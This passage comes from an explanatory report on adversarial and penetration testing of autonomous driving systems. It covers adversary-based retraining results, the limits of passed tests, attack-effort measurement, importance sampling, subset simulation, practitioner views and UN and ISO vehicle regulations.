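Fan and colleagues also reject the zero-sum game. They argue that an adversary trained to minimise the whole return may only make the ride slow or uncomfortable, so they reward theirs only for collisions. The ADV-0 paper argues, by contrast, that an adversary rewarded only for collisions misses failures such as stalling at a junction. The reward should match the failures the tester wants to find, so a tester concerned about needless stops has to reward the adversary for causing them. Rewarding collisions does not guarantee the most collisions. At Sharif and Marijan's junction, the adversary without that reward caused more.

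The table compares success rates for an ordinary policy (SAC), an earlier robust method (DARRL) and IGCARL:

| Largest permitted alteration | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL improves on existing methods by at least 27.9%. This is the relative gain from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. With the smallest alterations, IGCARL did slightly worse than both alternatives. Its performance in ordinary driving was only slightly reduced. Without an attack, it had no collisions and averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% slower than the fastest policy.

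In the last two rows, IGCARL succeeds more often against an adversary allowed alterations of 0.05 than against one limited to 0.03. This is odd because the first adversary can do everything the second can. Either the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit or the search missed stronger attacks. If the search missed them, IGCARL's true worst-case success rate at 0.05 would be at most 74.5%.

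*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) alternates between ordinary and dangerous runs. For the dangerous runs, a simple rule selects the nearest vehicle and a manoeuvre, such as sudden braking if it is in front or a cut-in if it is alongside. A vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edits the vehicle's expected path to make it more hazardous. Further steps smooth the path so that a real vehicle could follow it, but these steps don't check that the ego vehicle can escape.

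On three CARLA maps, VILTA's policy crashed in an average of 34% of dangerous runs, compared with 48% for VLM-RL, the driving method whose set-up it follows. In ordinary traffic, VILTA's policy crashed in 21% of runs and VLM-RL's in 25%, and VILTA's average speed was about 5% lower. The result for ordinary traffic could be due to chance, because there were only three random starts and the results differed widely between them. The tests also used VILTA's own rule to choose the vehicle that created the danger.

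A more conservative approach is to leave the original network unchanged and train a small addition to correct it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for three end-to-end models in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They generated training data without an adversary by rotating and stretching the models' planned paths, adding noise to them, and rendering what the cameras would then have seen. They used this data to train an adapter that suggests corrections. A second network picks the correction with the best expected outcome.

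In photorealistic simulation, one model's route completion rose from 39.4% to 93.6% and its score for avoiding collisions rose from 56.9 to 76.4. For another model, LTF, route completion rose from 65.2% to 93.1%, but the collision score fell from 71.3 to 70.8. A bad correction from the adapter can still make ordinary driving worse, but developers can restore the old behaviour by switching the adapter off, which is harder to do after retraining the whole policy.

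### How much the retraining results prove

All these improvements come from simulators, mostly with policies that receive exact positions or simplified images. A policy may learn to exploit how the simulator models braking or traffic, and the gain would then disappear on the road. A developer could check for this by staging a sample of the original failures on a track with both the old policy and the new one.

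The policies were also much weaker than commercial systems. Even the best one in the AlignADV experiment crashed in 11.8% of ordinary scenes, while Torc's truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs with sensor noise, though the tests differ. A policy that crashes that often can improve with almost any additional training. A good planner has less room to improve and can more easily get worse. If retraining doubled its collision rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 98 scenes would almost certainly not reveal the increase. Even if it had no collisions in those scenes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

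Comparisons by a method's own developers also need some caution. In the ADV-0 and AlignADV papers, training with CAT led to fewer collisions than training on recorded traffic. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the CAT policy crashed in 57% of dangerous runs and 29% of ordinary ones, more often than VLM-RL. The simulators and driving policies were different, so these results need not conflict, but they show how much a method's ranking depends on the set-up. The ADV-0 and AlignADV results are also not fully independent, because the papers share two senior researchers, Wei Ma and Jian Sun, and use the same simulator and source of traffic data.

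Before accepting a retrained policy, a developer should train a new adversary against it from scratch, with at least as many queries as the original adversary had. The original adversary was trained to exploit only the original policy's weaknesses, and the retrained policy has already been trained against it. The developer should also give a copy of the original policy the same amount of extra training in ordinary traffic. If that copy does as well as the retrained policy against the new adversary, the improvement came from the extra training, and finding and selecting failures added nothing.

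## What a passed penetration test shows

A developer whose testers have found no failures will want to tell regulators and passengers that the system is safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. The search was strong enough to find a failure if there was one.
2. The failures it looked for are the ones that matter.
3. The simulator behaves like the road.
4. The system has not changed since the test.
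5. The search found nothing.
6. The system is therefore safe.

The test itself establishes only the fifth step, so the developer needs separate evidence for the first four.

The strength of the search makes a large difference. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the system has a certain weakness, and a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing. The probability that the weakness exists then falls to

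(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The truck experiments showed how much a search can depend on a single training setting, so a good method does not guarantee a strong search. A tester can check a search's strength by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such faults, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Real faults may be harder to find, because testers can plant only the kinds of faults that somebody has thought of.

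A large number of passed runs may also mean very little. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of an ego vehicle that merges into a road on which another car is approaching. Let *x*_e and *x*_a be the distances of the ego vehicle and the other car from the merge point, and *v*_e and *v*_a their speeds. If both hold their speed, they can collide within a distance *d* of the merge point only if

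|*x*_e / *v*_e − *x*_a / *v*_a| ≤ *d* / *v*_e + *d* / *v*_a

With equal speeds and *d* = 5 metres, a collision is possible only if the two starting distances differ by no more than 10 metres. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, 81% of runs end safely even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance, and argue that a pass should count only if the vehicle had to change its speed to avoid a collision.

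The second premise fails if the safety property or the permitted disturbances leave something out. In the same study, the driving systems Autoware, MILE and TransFuser failed to change lanes from every starting state tested. A test that checked only for collisions could have passed all three. The truck experiments left out missed detections, so even a perfect result there would have given no evidence about them.

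The third premise is doubtful because simulators differ from the road, and a simulator that is too easy hides failures. The fourth rarely holds for long because developers release new software every few weeks or months. The tester has to run a new search after each update or retraining.

After a passed test, the developer can safely claim only that testers with a given level of knowledge, search method and number of queries found no violation of the tested property in the tested version. Attackers may make many more attempts than the testers did. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 150 independent attempts has an 86% chance of missing it. If 100 attackers then make 150 attempts each, they can expect it to work about 15 times in total.

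### Measuring how hard a protection is to defeat

To address this problem, Molina-Markham and colleagues at the US research organisation MITRE measure the effort an attack requires. If their tool, PARAPET, finds no disturbance that defeats a particular protection, it reports the attempts it made and estimates how many an adversary with a similar strategy would need.

Such an estimate is meaningful only with a precise threat model, a statement of what the adversary knows and can do. In Molina-Markham and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, the adversary has no access to the inside of the car and cannot alter digital data. It can attach a printed pattern to the sign and change the sign's height and its angle in three directions, but not its octagonal shape, so five numbers describe each attempt. The adversary knows the weights of Faster R-CNN, one of the car's two image-recognition networks,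 because anyone can download it.

The protection checks Faster R-CNN's output against that of a second network, YOLOv3, and against the car's location and a map. The researchers first recorded how closely the two networks agreed in 45 simulated drives without an adversary, in varied weather and on different roads. If the observations fit an attack better than ordinary driving, the system alerts the driver and hands over control.

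PARAPET gives each disturbance a graded score. An attack scores highest if the car misses the sign and the protection raises no alert, lower if the alert comes too late for safe braking, and lower still if the attack only causes a needless alert. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to choose the attempts and gave it 100 simulated drives to start from. These drives and the 150 unsuccessful attempts mentioned earlier took more than ten days in total.

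If those 150 attempts had been random draws, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the permitted disturbances succeed. But each step of the search depended on the previous ones, so this calculation does not strictly apply. It also does not show how well an attacker with a better strategy would do. The printed pattern was designed to fool Faster R-CNN, while the protection also relied on YOLOv3. An attacker who designed a pattern against both networks might need fewer attempts, and developers should assume that someone will try to design one.

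The researchers also scored a trivial protection that never raises an alert. On some disturbances, it scored about the same as the real protection. A tester who used only those disturbances as a fixed test set could not have told the two apart. One protection may also do better than another on a fixed set even though an adversary can more easily find new attacks against it. This is a good reason to run a fresh search for attacks against each protection and compare the effort required.

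To check the simulation, Molina-Markham and colleagues printed signs with low, average and high scores and drove a real car with a camera past them in a car park. The scores differed somewhat (for one sign, 0.68 in simulation and 0.82 on the car), but the signs ranked in the same order. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because three signs would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

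### Passing a harder test and failing an easier one

Many searches for dangerous scenarios rely on the inference that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. If the ego vehicle copes with a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead, the tester expects it to cope at 30 metres. Engineers often reason the same way when they test a bridge with the heaviest load it should ever carry and infer that it will hold lighter ones.

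Li and colleagues examined whether this holds for driving systems. They call one test harder than another if every safe response to the harder test is also safe in the easier one. Their scenarios were merges, lane changes and junctions with either yield signs or traffic lights. The ego vehicle starts at distance *x*_e from a conflict point at speed *v*_e. Another car approaches that point at the speed limit *v*_lim from a distance *x*_a, and a stationary car stands at a distance *x*_f beyond it. The ego vehicle can wait, or it can go first. Going first is safe if it reaches the conflict point before the approaching car and can then stop behind the stationary one:

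*T* ≤ *x*_a / *v*_lim and *B* ≤ *x*_f

Here *T* is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point under full acceleration, and *B* is its braking distance from its speed on arrival. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres away, moving at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². It reaches the point after 2.6 seconds at 10.2 m/s and then needs 10.5 metres to stop. If the speed limit is 15 m/s and we ignore the length of the vehicles, the ego vehicle can go first as long as the approaching car is at least 39 metres away. If that car is 60 metres away or more, the test is pointless because the ego vehicle would get there first without accelerating.

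The hardest test in which going first is still safe therefore puts the approaching car 39 metres away. A system that passes it should also pass at 45 or 50 metres, since it could respond in the same way.

Five of the eight open systems that Li and colleagues tested broke this rule. The table gives the share of test cases in which a system failed although it had passed a harder one:

| System | Design | Manoeuvre | Failed after passing a harder test |
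|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| TransFuser | End-to-end | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge | 4.9% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |

The table includes all four end-to-end systems but only one of the four modular ones. Its figures are shares of a set of constructed tests, so they do not measure how often the failures would happen in traffic. Some of the failures may also be random, since a system that fails one run in 20 would occasionally pass a hard test and fail an easy one. Repeating both tests several times would show whether the failure was random.

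Failures near the boundary between waiting and going were much more common. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the systems failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases, usually because they overestimated their ability to get across first. A search for small safety margins is well suited to finding these failures, but it may miss the ones in the table because they occur where the margin looks large.

Details that should make no difference can also change the outcome. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

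The result can also depend on the moment at which the test starts. The autopilot supplied with the CARLA simulator crossed a junction safely when it started at 5 m/s. The researchers then restarted it from a state it had passed through during that successful run, 2.7 metres further on at 6.3 m/s, with the approaching car where it had been at that moment. This time the autopilot accelerated less and collided. All eight systems showed such inconsistent acceleration, and seven showed inconsistent braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. This is a problem for tools such as Foresee, which cut a short clip out of a long drive, because a system may pass in the clip and fail in the full drive, or the reverse.

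Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot provide the guarantees a driving system needs, which they put at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, unless developers design the system to behave consistently. They doubt that anyone can ensure consistent behavior in an end-to-end design. A pass on the hardest case therefore does not replace penetration tests of easier ones. A statistical estimate of the failure rate does not require inferring performance in easy cases from performance in hard ones, because it samples both.

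### Turning adversarial runs into a failure probability

If an adversary makes a system crash in 10% of runs, the crash rate in ordinary traffic is not 10%, because the adversary chose unusual conditions. But the tester can correct for this with importance sampling if the probability of each choice is known.

Let *p*(**x**) be the probability of a sequence of disturbances **x** in ordinary use, and *q*(**x**) the probability that the adversary produces it. The weight of a run is

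*w*(**x**) = *p*(**x**) / *q*(**x**)

A sequence that the adversary produces 10,000 times as often as ordinary traffic does has a weight of 0.0001. With *N* runs, the estimated probability of failure is

*P* ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / *N*

This works because the adversary's preference for a sequence and its weight cancel out: *q*(**x**) × *p*(**x**) / *q*(**x**) = *p*(**x**).

If 100 of 1,000 runs fail and each failed run has a weight of 0.0001, the weights sum to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure probability of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that value. Ordinary random simulation would need about 11 million runs to reach the same precision.

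Equal weights are a convenient fiction, though. Suppose one of the 100 failures had a weight of 1 because the adversary happened to produce an ordinary sequence. The sum rises to 1.0099 and the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. Almost all of it now comes from one run. A useful warning sign is the effective number of failures,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is 100 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. Long runs make uneven weights more likely because the weight is a product over all the time steps. A ratio of 0.83 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 0.0001, while a ratio of 0.5 gives one of about 10⁻¹⁵.

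The estimate is also too low if the adversary never produces some kinds of failure, because those failures add nothing to the sum. An adversary that suffers from mode collapse may therefore crash the car in nearly every run and still give a poor estimate of the total probability. The tester can reduce both problems by drawing, say, one run in ten from the ordinary disturbance model. Every sequence **x** then has a probability of at least 0.1 × *p*(**x**), so no weight can exceed 10. Rare failures that the adversary misses will still seldom turn up.

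Many of the searches described earlier cannot provide weights. A genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimisation chooses each scenario based on the results of previous ones, and nobody knows the probability *q* that it would have chosen a different one. Li and colleagues point out that some published evaluations add up failures from ordinary and extreme tests without accounting for how often those situations occur.

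Even a good estimate covers only accidental failures, the *Np* term in the earlier sum, and does not measure how many people will try an attack.

### Subset simulation

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to divide it into larger ones. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the method, subset simulation, to the study of rare structural failures and to an older technique called importance splitting. The tester defines a series of increasingly dangerous events, each of which contains the next. For a cut-in, these might be a smallest gap below 12 metres, below 5 metres, below 1 metre and finally zero. If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are these events and *F*ₘ is the failure, then

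*P*(*F*ₘ) = *P*(*F*₁) × *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × *P*(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁)

In practice, the results determine the thresholds:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs with ordinary disturbances and set the first threshold so that the worst 100 fall below it. *P*(*F*₁) is then 0.1.
2. Starting from those 100 runs, make small random changes to the disturbances. Accept a change with a probability that depends on how likely the new disturbances are in ordinary use.
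3. Simulate the changed run. If its margin is above the threshold, discard it and count the old run again.
4. Continue until there are 1,000 runs below the threshold, then set a new threshold at the worst 100 of these.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply the shares.

If the threshold reaches zero after five stages, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each of the other four takes about 900, so the total is about 4,600. Ordinary simulation would need 100,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

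Like the diffusion method DiFS, the procedure approaches failures through a falling threshold, but it also estimates the probability of failure instead of only producing examples. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) explains that the procedure needs only inputs and outputs. It therefore suits a black-box tester who controls the disturbances.

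However, the 1,000 runs in a later stage all descend from 100 earlier ones, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent runs would. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) warns that efficiency and accuracy can depend strongly on how the tester generates the changes. Small changes leave the runs nearly identical, while large ones force the tester to discard most of the new runs. The method can also overlook a failure that no chain of gradually worse runs leads to. Systems that fail easy tests after passing hard ones may have such isolated failures, surrounded by runs that the first threshold discards because they are too far from failure.

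### What practitioners say they need

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a large car company what they thought of recent research. One of the papers they discussed describes a method that learns traffic behaviour from recorded car-following, then uses subset simulation to estimate how often a black-box driving system fails. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and they saw the large number of dimensions in real scenarios as the main limitation.

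This is surprising because *Imprecise Subset Simulation* describes the method as efficient in such spaces. The reason may be that a structural engineer often starts from a known probability distribution, whereas a driving tester has to estimate how the speeds, gaps and decisions of several road users depend on one another. The practitioners mentioned these correlations when they discussed how to measure test coverage. If the estimated distribution is wrong, subset simulation will calculate a wrong probability, even if it does so efficiently.

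The practitioners proposed 12 open questions, and five of the practitioners rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for first place at 4.4: how a system's architecture should affect its testing, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The question of how to establish that a simulator is credible scored 4.2, and the question of how to reuse safety evidence after software updates scored 3.8. These four questions correspond closely to the premises of the assurance argument.

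The researchers then searched for papers on the two leading questions. Of the 17 they selected from 1,389 search results, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about completeness. That paper's method selects scenarios from real driving according to the skills they require, such as changing lane, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found it relevant, but they still had no agreed coverage target or way to connect coverage with safety. Research seems to have produced far more methods for finding failures than for showing that few remain. The sample comes from one company and a deliberately quick review, so the exact proportions matter less than the overall imbalance.

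The practitioners valued tests at the limit of what a vehicle can physically manage, because differences between systems are clearest there. They were more sceptical of changes to individual pixels, which may not correspond to anything a camera would record.

### What regulations and standards require

A passed penetration test does not count as proof of safety under any of the main rules, and the way those rules divide the subject is poorly suited to attacks on driving behaviour.

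UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to operate a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and sufficiently test the vehicle type's security measures before approval. The approval authority or its technical service also tests a sample of the measures, focusing on high risks. The regulation does not specify how many attacks a vehicle must withstand.

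ISO/SAE 21434, the standard with the feasibility scores discussed earlier, describes the engineering process in more detail. It lists penetration testing and fuzzing among the ways to look for remaining vulnerabilities, but largely leaves developers to decide which tests to run and how extensive they should be.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It requires developers to test known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A manufacturer could treat an altered stop sign as a cybersecurity threat to the camera, but a hostile driver who touches no electronics and breaks no traffic law does not fit easily into any of the three documents. A developer who wants to cover such attacks has to include them deliberately.

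The new UN rules for automated driving systems look at the vehicle's behaviour as a whole. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, manufacturers must:

- run a safety management system;
- validate the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- present a safety case, a documented argument that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task;
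- monitor the vehicles in service and report on them.

Manufacturers must also ensure that their tests are credible and show that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, in the trade publication All About Industries, describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. The drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed test methods with pass-or-fail criteria, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. The PARAPET result supports this approach, since developers could tune a system to a fixed set of tests. But the approach depends heavily on how critically the authorities read the safety case. A penetration test can serve as evidence in the safety case if the developer describes the threat model and the search,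 and states the number of queries and the software version.

The EU already takes a similar approach to approving fully automated vehicles. Its rules combine tests with manufacturer documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted identical technical requirements under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, China and Canada, they are a global technical regulation, but countries do not have to recognise one another's approvals. Under the 1958 agreement, which provides for mutual recognition, they form draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified that agreement's member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless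 more than a fifth of them object.
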